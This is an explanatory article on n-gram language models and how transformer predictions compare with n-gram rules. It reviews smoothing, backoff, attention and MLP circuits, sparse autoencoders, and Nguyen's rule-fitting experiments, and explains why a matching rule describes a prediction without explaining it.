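# From N-gram Descriptions of Transformer Predictions to Explanations of Their Internal Circuits

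## Background: next-token prediction, n-grams and circuits

An n-gram statistic records how often a short run of words occurs in a text and what tends to follow it. Transformer language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, often make predictions that these counts can reproduce. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's predictions, and a small number of papers now apply its tools to n-grams.

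Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. In 79% of cases, the model's top candidate for the next token matched that of the best-fitting rule built from counts over the training stories. Nguyen called this a description and left the explanation open. The rule is chosen after seeing the model's output, so it describes the prediction but doesn't show how the model produced it.

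### From tokens to counts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer splits rare words into smaller known pieces, so even a new name becomes a sequence of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to 1 and together form the next-token distribution. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A sensible distribution puts much of its probability on "blue" or "clear" and almost none on "refrigerator".

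One could try to estimate that distribution by finding every copy of the opening in a large corpus and counting what came next. The trouble is that people keep writing new sentences, and even the whole web holds too few copies of most of them. An n-gram model therefore cuts the history short. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens (a bigram has two, a trigram three), and an n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous n−1 alone. Write h for those n−1 tokens, w for a candidate next token and C for a count over the corpus. The estimate is then

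P(w | h) = C(h w) / C(h)

which is the share of occurrences of h that had w right after them. Statisticians call it the maximum likelihood estimate, because no other choice of probabilities makes the training text itself more probable. With n = 1 there is no history, and the model returns plain word frequencies, the unigram distribution.

The Berkeley Restaurant Project was a 1990s dialogue system that answered questions about places to eat. Here are some bigram counts from its corpus of 9,332 sentences, as reported by Jurafsky and Martin. The rows show the first word of each pair and the columns show the second.

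| | want | to | eat | chinese | food | total count of the row word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2,533 |
| want | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 927 |
| to | 0 | 4 | 686 | 2 | 0 | 2,417 |
| eat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 746 |
| chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 158 |

"Want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so P(to | want) is 0.66. P(food | chinese), calculated the same way, is 0.52. Some patterns in bigram counts come from English grammar, such as the tendency of verbs to follow "to". Others have more to do with what people in Berkeley like to eat, such as "chinese" following "want" six times and "english" only once. So when a network's prediction agrees with a bigram count, the network may have learned that particular pair or a more general pattern that produces it.

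Longer histories improve the predictions up to a point. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, built models up to 20-grams on as many as 284 million words of business news and found that the gains had levelled off by 5- to 7-grams.

### Contexts that the corpus lacks

Twelve of the twenty-five cells above are zero, even though Jurafsky and Martin chose words that go well together. Zeros are much more common with longer n-grams. Goodman gives the example of a corpus in which "party on" occurs twenty times but is never followed by "Tuesday". The maximum likelihood estimate for "Tuesday" after "party on" is then 0, which is too low. A single zero also makes the probability of the whole text 0. Smoothing methods take some probability from n-grams that occur in the corpus and give it to n-grams that don't.

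The crudest method adds a constant δ to every count. With V for the size of the vocabulary,

P(w | h) = (C(h w) + δ) / (C(h) + δV)

No candidate gets zero probability any more, but the probabilities of pairs that do occur can fall sharply. The Berkeley vocabulary has 1,446 words, and with δ = 1 the probability of "to" after "want" drops from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much of the total goes to pairs that never occur. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, point out a second flaw. If the corpus has neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou", the method gives both the same probability, even though "the" is much more common than "thou".

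Interpolation repairs this by mixing in shorter contexts. In the version named after Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer,

P(w | h) = λ(h) · C(h w)/C(h) + (1 − λ(h)) · P(w | h′)

where h′ is h without its oldest token and λ(h) is a weight between 0 and 1. The last term is itself a mixture of the same form, so the formula runs down through shorter and shorter contexts to the unigram distribution, where "the" beats "thou". A context with plentiful counts earns a large λ, and a rare one leans on its shorter relatives. Engineers fit the weights on text that they have held out from the counting. On the counted text itself the best value of every λ would be 1, since raw counts always fit their own corpus best.

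Backoff consults the shorter context only when the longer one fails. Slava Katz's version has two cases:

P(w | h) = d(C(h w)) / C(h), if C(h w) > 0

P(w | h) = α(h) · P(w | h′), otherwise

Here d(r) is a discounted count, usually somewhat below the observed count r, and α(h) is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The discount comes from a formula by the statistician I. J. Good, d(r) = (r + 1) · n(r+1) / n(r), where n(r) is the number of different n-grams that occur exactly r times. The count is discounted because an n-gram seen once in a huge corpus probably got there by luck, so its raw frequency overstates how common it is.

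In current research, "backoff" can also mean either of two simpler methods. "Stupid backoff" skips the discount and multiplies by a fixed factor, typically 0.4, each time it shortens the context. The scores no longer sum to 1, but they take little computation on very large corpora. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used it to compare corpus counts with language models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context together accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities that the models gave to words. The model in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) drops the oldest token only if the context itself never occurs in the corpus. Under that definition, "Tuesday" after "party on" would still have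 a probability of zero, because "party on" does occur.

Interpolation always combines estimates from longer and shorter contexts, whereas backoff uses the shorter context only when the longer n-gram has not been seen. Goodman reports that interpolation usually works better, because a backoff model that has seen an n-gram only once or twice relies on that poor estimate alone. The distinction also matters for transformers. Nguyen describes his model as "performing back-off" when its prediction is close to the statistics of a shortened context, but this describes only the model's outputs, and a network that blended several contexts internally could produce very similar ones. Goodman also tried skipping models, which leave out some words of the context, for example predicting from the second-last and third-last words but not the last. Nguyen's rules, which keep, drop or marginalize each token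 of the context, are a more general form of the same idea.

### Counts over the corpus and counts over the prompt

The literature uses "n-gram" for two quantities that a transformer has to obtain in different ways. The first is corpus statistics, which are counts over the training data. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gives the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". A model can predict "Obama" the first time "Barack" appears in a prompt. Since it can't access its training data at that point, the association must be stored in its weights.

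In-context statistics are counts over the prompt. Suppose a story introduces Zilpha Crane, a name that occurs nowhere in the training data. The next time "Zilpha" appears, "Crane" is a very good guess for the next word. The model's weights can't store this pair in advance, so training can only supply a procedure for finding the earlier "Zilpha" and looking up what came after it. Older language models handled such cases with a separate cache of recent words, and Goodman found that a cache of trigrams helped almost twice as much as a cache of single words.

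*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of statistic in one synthetic task. Its sequences were generated from the bigram frequencies of Shakespeare's text, with a 65-character vocabulary, except that a few trigger characters each had a fixed successor that was chosen anew for every sequence. A model could store the ordinary bigrams, which were the same everywhere, but had to use the current sequence to predict what followed a trigger. When the triggers were the same in all sequences, a two-layer transformer correctly predicted over 99% of the successors after their first appearance, against about 55% for a one-layer transformer. The two-layer model had developed an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier places resembling the current one and promotes what followed them. These are toy models, but the gap between them is good evidence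 that using prompt counts requires machinery that using stored bigrams does not.

Later theoretical work often studies learning from the prompt and knowledge from training separately, or combines them by design. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), every sequence comes from its own randomly drawn n-gram model, so a good predictor has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) combines an induction head with a feed-forward layer that stores knowledge from training. Nguyen's rules use only corpus counts, and he says that they leave out learning from the prompt.

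### Inside a decoder-only transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The embedding table W_E holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for the token at position i is the starting value of that position's residual stream, x_i. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position, while many recent ones encode position in the attention step.

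A stack of layers then updates the stream. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to what is already there:

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Blocks only add to the stream, so information from one block stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

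Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their results separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head splits into two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head looks. It computes a score for the current position i and each position j up to i,

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

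and after a rescaling, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights a(i, j) that sum to 1. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head writes from there. The head adds Σ_j a(i, j) · W_OV x_j to the stream at position i. Because W_QK and W_OV are separate matrices, a researcher can study where a head looks apart from what it does with the token it finds.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It computes W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The intermediate values are the block's neurons, and there are usually about four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. One sets the pattern in the stream that activates the neuron, and the other is what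 the neuron adds to the stream in response.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U maps the stream at the final position to one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution. Each block only adds to the stream, so the logits are a sum of contributions from the embedding, the heads and the MLP blocks, and it makes sense to ask how much of a prediction came from a particular head. Real models also normalize the stream before each block, but interpretability work often treats this as a rescaling and leaves it out of the equations.

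In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved that transformers can represent any n-gram model exactly if their attention is hard or sparse, meaning that a head can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. Ordinary softmax attention can only bring those weights close to zero. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may well find different ones.

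### Circuits, features and interventions

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are either components, such as heads and MLP blocks, or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The term also has a narrower use, for the QK and OV circuits of a single head.

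A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that represents a recognizable property of that input, such as being in French. The projection of the activations onto this direction measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues also allow features with more complicated shapes than a direction. They require that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the model's behaviour accordingly, since correlation with the property is not enough.

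Features seldom line up with single neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to unrelated things can arise in other ways.

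Sparse autoencoders try to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that encodes an activation vector h as a much longer list z of feature strengths and then rebuilds h from z. Its training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + c · ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector D(z), and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. These features are often readable but not fully reliable. Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of them. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction.

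Researchers test whether the model uses a part by intervening on it. Ablation removes the part, typically by replacing its output with zero or with its average, and measures how the prediction changes. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, say one that ends in "Barack" and one that ends in "Angela", and copies one part's activation from the first run into the second. If the probability of "Obama" rises in the second run, that activation carried information about which name came before. Neither method guarantees a complete account, since other parts may contribute to the same behaviour along other paths.

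Suppose a transformer gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want", the same as in the Berkeley table. This probability could come from a neuron that responds to "want", or from a few attention heads that have learned how English verbs combine. The count is equally consistent with both explanations, so we still need to find out which parts of the model compute the probability.

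## Describing a transformer's predictions with n-gram rules

The Berkeley example compared one probability with one count. With a longer context, there are many counts to choose from, since one could look up its last word, its last three words, or its first and last words with anything in between. Nguyen turned these options into a small grammar of rules and, for every prediction of a trained transformer, searched for the rule that came closest to that prediction.

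### Keep, drop or marginalize

A rule assigns one of three symbols to each token of the context: + keeps the token, − drops it so that its neighbours become adjacent, and ∗ marginalizes it, meaning that any token may fill its position. For the context "the sleepy dog", the rule +−+ gives the pattern "the dog", while +∗+ gives "the", then any one token, then "dog". The phrase "the big dog" therefore matches +∗+ but not +−+.

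Write h for the context, as before, α for the rule and α(h) for the pattern that the rule makes out of the context. The rule's prediction is

P_α(w | h) = C(α(h) w) / C(α(h))

This is the maximum likelihood estimate again, with a pattern in place of an exact run of tokens. Where the pattern contains a ∗, both counts are sums over everything that could fill the position:

P(w | the ∗ dog) = Σ_x C(the x dog w) / Σ_x C(the x dog)

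The rules use no smoothing, and a pattern that never occurs in the training data gives no prediction at all.

The table below applies three rules to "the sleepy dog", using counts from an imaginary corpus in which only three words follow these patterns.

| rule | pattern | occurrences (invented) | slept | barked | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | the sleepy dog | 4 | 3 (0.75) | 1 (0.25) | 0 (0.00) |
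| +−+ | the dog | 1,000 | 100 (0.10) | 400 (0.40) | 500 (0.50) |
| +∗+ | the [any token] dog | 200 | 60 (0.30) | 80 (0.40) | 60 (0.30) |

The rule +++ uses the whole context but is based on only four occurrences. Dropping "sleepy" raises that number to 1,000 but loses the word's connection to sleeping. The rule +∗+ accepts any word in place of "sleepy", so it counts only the places where some word comes between "the" and "dog". In this corpus, those dogs sleep more often than the ones in "the dog".

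Nguyen grouped the rules into three nested sets. Suffix rules keep only an unbroken run of the most recent tokens, so they are ordinary n-gram models of different lengths. Subgram rules may keep or drop any token. The full set allows all three symbols. He raised the maximum context length for each set from one token to seven. At seven tokens, there are seven suffix rules, while the full set has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible strings of symbols, some of which describe the same pattern.

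### Finding the closest rule

To compare a rule with the model, Nguyen used the variational distance between their next-token distributions p and q:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ_w |p(w) − q(w)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. It equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn p into q. The optimal rule for a context is the one whose prediction has the smallest distance to the model's prediction.

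Suppose that a model, also invented, reads "the sleepy dog" and gives "slept", "barked" and "ran" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its distance is 0.35 to +++, 0.30 to +−+ and 0.10 to +∗+, so +∗+ is the optimal rule. But the top token of +∗+ is "barked", while the model's is "slept". The rule +++ has "slept" on top, but it is the furthest of the three from the model. The rule with the closest distribution can therefore have a different top token from the model. For his headline figures, Nguyen picks the rule by distance and then checks whether its top token matches the model's, a measure he calls top-1 accuracy.

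Both outcomes occur in one of his examples, a story from outside the training data about a rhinoceros called Roxy. After "Roxy loved to", the model ranks "play" first. The optimal rule, ". ∗ loved to" (a full stop, any token, then "loved to"), also ranks "play" first, although the story continues with "climb". A few tokens later, after "She", the model ranks "would" first, but the optimal rule, "loved to climb ∗ She", ranks "climbed" first, which is the next word in the story.

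The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence would have been awkward here because it becomes infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the other, and unsmoothed rules give zero probability to many tokens. Nguyen also tried the largest difference in probability on any single token. This simpler measure gives slightly higher agreement, but it can be small for two very flat distributions even if they spread their probability over different tokens. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over more than 32,000 tokens, so this measure would place it near many useless rules. He therefore kept the variational distance for most of the analysis.

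### Agreement on stories and on Wikipedia

The 12-layer, 160-million-parameter transformer was trained on four passes through the TinyStories training set, which has about 480 million tokens. Nguyen counted every n-gram in the same 2,048-token sequences that the model received in training and stored the counts in databases. He then compared the model's predictions with those of the n-gram rules on 100 stories from the validation set, about 22,000 tokens.

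As a baseline, he included a backoff rule that can be applied without knowing the model's output. It uses the longest suffix of the context, up to the maximum length, that occurs in the training data. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which each kind of rule had the same top candidate as the model, and the average variational distance at seven tokens.

| rule | 1 token of context | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 7 tokens | distance at 7 tokens |
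|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| backoff | 30.0 | 42.5 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 0.466 |
| best suffix rule | 30.0 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 0.381 |
| best subgram rule | 30.0 | 44.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 0.335 |
| best of all rules | 30.0 | 44.8 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 0.274 |

Picking rules by the largest single difference in probability raises the last agreement figure from 78.0% to 78.9%, the 79% of the paper's abstract.

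Backoff and the best suffix rule choose from the same seven candidates. They differ only in that backoff must take the longest one that occurs, while the best suffix rule can be any of them. The best suffix rule does almost nine percentage points better, so the longest match is often a poor guide to what the model predicts.

One reason is that long matches are rare. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built several kinds of n-gram model from a 529-million-token subset of TinyStories and found that 60% of the 8-grams appeared only once. One of their models looked up the longest matching suffix and mixed the result with plain word frequencies. Its predictions improved up to 4-grams, then got worse and levelled off. The transformers in the same comparison kept improving with more context up to 32-grams, the longest tested. A transformer can evidently use long contexts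 that have almost no exact matches in the corpus.

Dropping and marginalizing tokens get around this to some extent, since a pattern with gaps matches more places than an exact run. They also add candidate rules, and adding candidates can never increase the distance to the closest rule. Nguyen considered the extreme case of a rule set with one rule per vocabulary entry, each putting all its probability on that entry. This set would reach 100% agreement and describe nothing, but each of its rules would be at a distance of at least 0.5 from any prediction that splits its probability evenly between two tokens. In his experiment, the average distance falls from 0.466 for backoff to 0.274 for the full set, which rules out the trivial case. Even so, the optimal rule puts on average more than a quarter of its probability on different tokens from the model, a difference that the agreement figure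 doesn't measure.

The model's top candidate was the true next token 69.6% of the time on the validation set, while the best rule agreed with the model 78.0% of the time. The two must therefore agree on a wrong token, as they did with "play", for at least about 8% of all tokens, or more than a quarter of the model's errors. These shared errors are better evidence for the rules than agreement on correct tokens. Any two good predictors will both predict "time" after "Once upon a", but they are less likely to choose the same wrong token by coincidence because there are many wrong tokens to choose from.

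For Wikipedia, Nguyen trained a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, for one pass over 4.4 billion tokens. The rules were tested on ten held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens each. When the largest single difference was used to pick the rule, the best of all seven-token rules matched the model's top candidate 67.7% of the time. The best subgram rule reached 59.0%, the best suffix rule 52.7% and backoff 43.9%. The model itself predicted 54.9% of the tokens correctly. Wikipedia is harder to predict than children's stories, but its larger corpus also contains more n-grams for the rules to use, and Nguyen suggests that these two effects partly offset each other. Backoff does particularly badly on Wikipedia, where its agreement with the model stops improving after four tokens and its largest single difference from the model grows from 0.36 with three tokens of context to 0.41 with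 seven.

The number of occurrences behind an optimal rule varies widely. When Nguyen allowed only suffix rules on the Roxy story, the closest rule after "Roxy loved to" was "loved to", which occurs 546,806 times in the training data. After "rocks, and hills. One day", it was the six-token suffix ", and hills. One day", which occurs once. The next token is a comma, which is easy to predict from "One day" alone. A pattern that occurs once puts all its probability on one token, so this rule may have been the closest only because the model's prediction was similarly concentrated. The match is therefore weak evidence that "hills" influenced the model's prediction of the comma.

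### Predictions that training runs share

Nguyen looked for a property that separates predictions close to a rule from those that aren't. Context frequency is an obvious candidate, since a model has more opportunity to learn what follows a common context. He trained the 160-million-parameter model five times on TinyStories, changing only the order of the data, and measured how far the models' predictions for seven-token contexts were from the rule that keeps all seven tokens. The distance was small for common contexts but ranged from small to large for rare ones, so frequency alone doesn't explain which predictions are close to the rule.

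A better indicator was model variance, which measures how much the five models' predictions for a context differ. If a single rule is within ε of all five models, then by the triangle inequality no two models can be more than 2ε apart, so a context with high variance can't have one rule that fits every model. The converse isn't guaranteed, but when the five models agreed closely, there was usually a suffix rule close to their predictions, even if the rule that keeps all seven tokens was far away.

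Nguyen looked at a smaller case, the 691 different two-token contexts in TinyStories that consist of the start-of-story marker and a first word. Three rules are relevant here, based on both tokens, the first word alone, or the start marker alone. For some rare first words, the five models agreed with one another but not with the rule for both tokens. Nearly all of these outliers disappeared once Nguyen allowed the other two rules, because the models' predictions were close to what usually follows that word anywhere, or to what usually follows the start marker. It wasn't enough for either the pair or the word alone to be common, since the larger of the two counts predicted the fit poorly.

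The pattern was almost the same for about 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia. Runs may agree where the training data determine the prediction and differ where the prediction depends on the order of the data. Counts summarize the data regardless of its order, so they can only fit predictions that the data determine. Agreement between runs helps predict whether a rule will fit a context, but not which rule, and measuring it requires training the same model several times. Comparing five runs that differ only in data order is also a fairly limited test of what makes predictions the same across runs.

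Michaelov and colleagues trained three kinds of language model on the same web text: a transformer with 160 million parameters, and two models that don't use attention in the usual way, Mamba (130 million) and RWKV (169 million). They trained each kind from six random starts. From the 80th training step on, the log probabilities these models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93 across random starts and architectures. Much of what a small language model predicts therefore seems to depend on the data rather than on the particular network. That is encouraging for describing predictions with n-gram counts, but it also means we can learn little about the network from a good fit.

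Nguyen tested the transformer on short contexts by themselves, but in training it nearly always processes a token within a much longer passage. To see how much this matters, he trained a second 160-million-parameter model in which every token could attend only to itself, so it could learn only the bigram distribution. Across all 22,800 distinct tokens of TinyStories, the restricted model's predictions were much closer to the bigram rule than the original model's. Some of the distance between a transformer and a short rule is therefore a side effect of training on long passages. In both models the distance was larger for rare tokens, which Nguyen attributes to a failure of optimization.

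### From short rules to long ones

The fit between model and rules also changes during training. Nguyen saved the 160-million-parameter TinyStories model at intervals and measured the distance between its predictions and those of the optimal rule for each maximum context length. All the distances fell at first. For rules with up to four tokens of context they later rose, while for six and seven tokens they were still falling at the end of training. He describes this as curriculum-style learning, in which the model moves from simple statistics to more complex ones. Nobody arranged the stories from easy to hard, so the order must come from the learning process.

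He also checked the optimal rules against the stories. With two or more tokens of context, the share of optimal rules whose top candidate was the true next token kept rising, even after the distance to the model had stopped falling. The rules don't change during training, because their counts come from the complete training set. Nguyen compares them to a fixed mesh in the space of possible predictions, through which the model moves. The model can drift away from the mesh while the nearest point on it becomes a better predictor.

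Michaelov and colleagues found the same progression with a different method and many more models. Nguyen picked a new rule for each token, while they used the same five statistics throughout, the unigram to 5-gram probabilities of words. They calculated how strongly each statistic correlated with the models' predictions at every stage of training. The correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by bigrams and then longer n-grams. This pattern held across 1,418 saved models and every model size they tested. Mamba and RWKV went through the same phases, which suggests that the order comes from next-word prediction and doesn't require attention heads. However, the researchers trained the Mamba and RWKV models for only 4,000 steps, so their later development is unknown.

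Their figure of 98% of variance explained comes from early in this process. The three measures behind it (word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context) fit best when the influence of word frequency peaks, where they explain at least 86% of the variance in every model. The fit then drops, most of all in the largest models, but even there the measures still explain more than half of the variance. By then the largest models already outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, and the researchers infer that the largest models' predictions reflect more complex cues.

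*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* offers a possible explanation for why models might pause at short contexts before moving on to longer ones. It analyses a simplified two-layer transformer that has to estimate n-gram probabilities from its prompt. The paper constructs weights that make the model use a shorter context than it should, and proves that the gradient there approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger. Because training follows the gradient, it can stay near such weights for a long time. The proof concerns counts over the prompt, so it applies only by analogy to counts over the corpus.

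### A sign of overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Engineers normally detect this with validation text that they keep out of training. Nguyen found a way to detect overfitting using only the training text.

He trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for ten passes over TinyStories, enough to make it overfit. Its loss (a measure of how little probability it gave to the true next token) kept falling on the training stories but eventually rose on the validation stories. He then measured the loss again, showing the model only the last one to seven tokens before each prediction. With two or more tokens, the losses on training and validation text stayed close together, and both eventually rose.

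The two curves stay close together because short runs of tokens recur across many texts. The words "loved to" appear in many stories, so having memorized one of them doesn't help the model predict the next token when its context is only "loved to". Its loss on short contexts therefore measures how well it has learned general statistics, whichever text the contexts come from. Nguyen proposes evaluating the model regularly on short pieces of training text and stopping training when this loss begins to rise.

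He proposes that an overfitting model uses its capacity to memorize full contexts at the expense of learning the statistics of shorter ones. The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the model could also get worse at very short contexts, which make up a tiny share of its training contexts, simply by specializing in long ones. The evidence comes from one model size and one collection of very simple stories, so the method would need testing on more varied text before it could replace a validation set.

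### Larger models and later work

Nguyen compared models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters after a single pass through the data. N-gram rules fit the larger models about as well as the smaller ones, although larger models learn to do more and might be expected to fit worse. On Wikipedia, the models' accuracy at predicting the next token rose with size from 50.0% to 54.9%, while agreement with the best seven-token rule stayed within a tenth of a point of 67.7%. On TinyStories, agreement stayed between 79.2% and 79.6%. The variational distance at seven tokens on Wikipedia fell slightly with size, from 0.397 to 0.388, but the largest single difference rose from 0.135 to 0.150. Nguyen left a fuller study of scale to later work.

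Later studies with fixed n-grams did find that agreement declines as models get larger. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares language models with a 5-gram model built from Wikipedia. In the Pythia family of transformers, the rank correlation with the 5-gram model was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The paper also uses cloze tests, in which people fill in the next word of a sentence. The 5-gram scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the language models' predictions but only 0.18 with people's answers. Michaelov and colleagues likewise found that larger models end up further from the shorter n-grams than smaller models do.

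These results may be compatible with Nguyen's. A model that relied on different parts of the context from one token to the next could move away from every fixed n-gram and still have some rule close to each of its predictions. His range of model sizes may also have been too narrow to show the decline, or choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction may conceal it. Fitting the full rule set to the larger Pythia models, whose training data are public, would help decide between these explanations.

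So far, researchers have used Nguyen's findings more than his rules. Michaelov and colleagues cite the 68% to 79% agreement as evidence that language models make n-gram-like predictions, and note that their own three measures need only one set of weights for a whole model, rather than a choice of rule for each token. Das and colleagues cite the study among those that treat neural networks as estimators of n-gram probabilities. Instead of plain counts, they propose the tree-gram, a trainable model that combines neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree. On TinyStories, it performs about as well as transformers up to roughly 8-grams, then falls behind the deeper transformers. Neither paper applies the rule sets to a new model.

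Nguyen doubts that rules about individual tokens could describe a state-of-the-art model doing a real task, such as writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that such a model may apply higher-order rules, with categories of words in place of single tokens, and adds that the right ones would be hard to formulate. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules of this kind in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Under such a rule, the name of any Canadian city followed later by "speaks" could make "English" more likely.

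## Why a matching rule does not yet explain a prediction

Nguyen distinguishes the form of a prediction from its selection. The form is the function that turns the context into a next-token distribution, such as the counts of what follows "the ∗ dog". Selection determines which form applies in which context. His paper looks for simple forms and leaves selection open. In a footnote he says a description only has to match one prediction at a time, after the fact, while with an explanation one "can predict in advance why and when a particular rule approximates" the model.

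The optimal rule is the one whose prediction is closest to the model's, so one has to run the model before picking it. For a new context, the rules alone give hundreds of candidate predictions and no way to choose among them.

Backoff, which doesn't need the model's output, had an average distance of 0.466 on TinyStories, compared with 0.274 for the best rule chosen in hindsight. A method that chose a rule from the full set in advance could not get below 0.274, and it would be useful only if it got below 0.466.

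### Rules that nearly tie

After "Roxy loved to", Nguyen's closest rule was ". ∗ loved to" in the full set and "loved to" among the suffix rules. Both rank "play" first, as the model does, but only the first includes the full stop before the name. If the full stop matters to the model, its prediction should depend on whether the name opens the sentence. The model's prediction for this one context is compatible with either rule.

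If the predictions of two rules are within δ of each other, then by the triangle inequality their distances to the model differ by at most δ. When δ is small, another training run could change which rule is optimal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about false discoveries in the field, recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers report all of them rather than choose one arbitrarily. For n-gram rules, this would mean listing every rule within some tolerance of the best. Nguyen lists only the closest, so we don't know how often near-ties occur.

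Some indirect evidence suggests that they are common. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much recent text three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token correctly and with a clear lead over the runner-up. It used only cases where the model succeeded with the full text. In 75–80% of the sequences from long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough. The models often needed more text to keep the whole predicted distribution nearly the same, and under a strict threshold they needed almost all of the text in many sequences from shorter documents. The shortest window tested was 32 tokens, so the result doesn't carry over directly to seven-token rules. But where earlier tokens make little difference to the prediction, rules that differ only in those tokens will probably be hard to tell apart.

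### How many rules the search covers

Many of the 3⁷ strings of symbols describe the same pattern. Between two kept tokens, only the number of ∗ symbols matters. For example, Nguyen's tokenizer splits "Roxy" into "R" and "oxy", so the pattern ". ∗ loved to" marginalizes one of these tokens and drops the other, and either choice gives the same pattern. A rule that begins with − or ∗ is also equivalent to a shorter rule.

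If every rule starts with a kept token, it can be split into blocks, each made up of a kept token and the dropped or marginalized tokens after it. In a block of length k, anywhere from 0 to k − 1 of the symbols after the kept token can be ∗, which gives k versions of the block. The number of distinct rules of length n is therefore the product of the block lengths, summed over all ways of splitting n into blocks. For n = 3, the splits are 3, 2+1, 1+2 and 1+1+1, which give 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 rules.

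The table continues this up to seven tokens. The last column is the average variational distance between the best rule and the 160-million-parameter TinyStories model.

| maximum context | rules of exactly this length | all rules so far, with the unigram | average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 21 | 34 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 55 | 89 | 0.370 |
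| 6 | 144 | 233 | 0.316 |
| 7 | 377 | 610 | 0.274 |

The paper gives the same totals for one to six tokens but 378 for seven, and the conference version of Nguyen's paper repeats that figure. Since 378 is 377 + 1, it seems to include the unigram and omit the rules of lengths one to six. The error understates the size of the search but doesn't change the results. For any given context, the effective number of rules is smaller than 610, because many patterns never occur in the corpus and others give almost the same prediction.

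The distance falls in every row, but adding rules can never make it rise. Even a few hundred rules built from unrelated sentences would lower the average again, because some of them would occasionally be closer to the model's prediction than any real rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience study with a similar problem. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that when the data don't single out one explanation, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the candidates.

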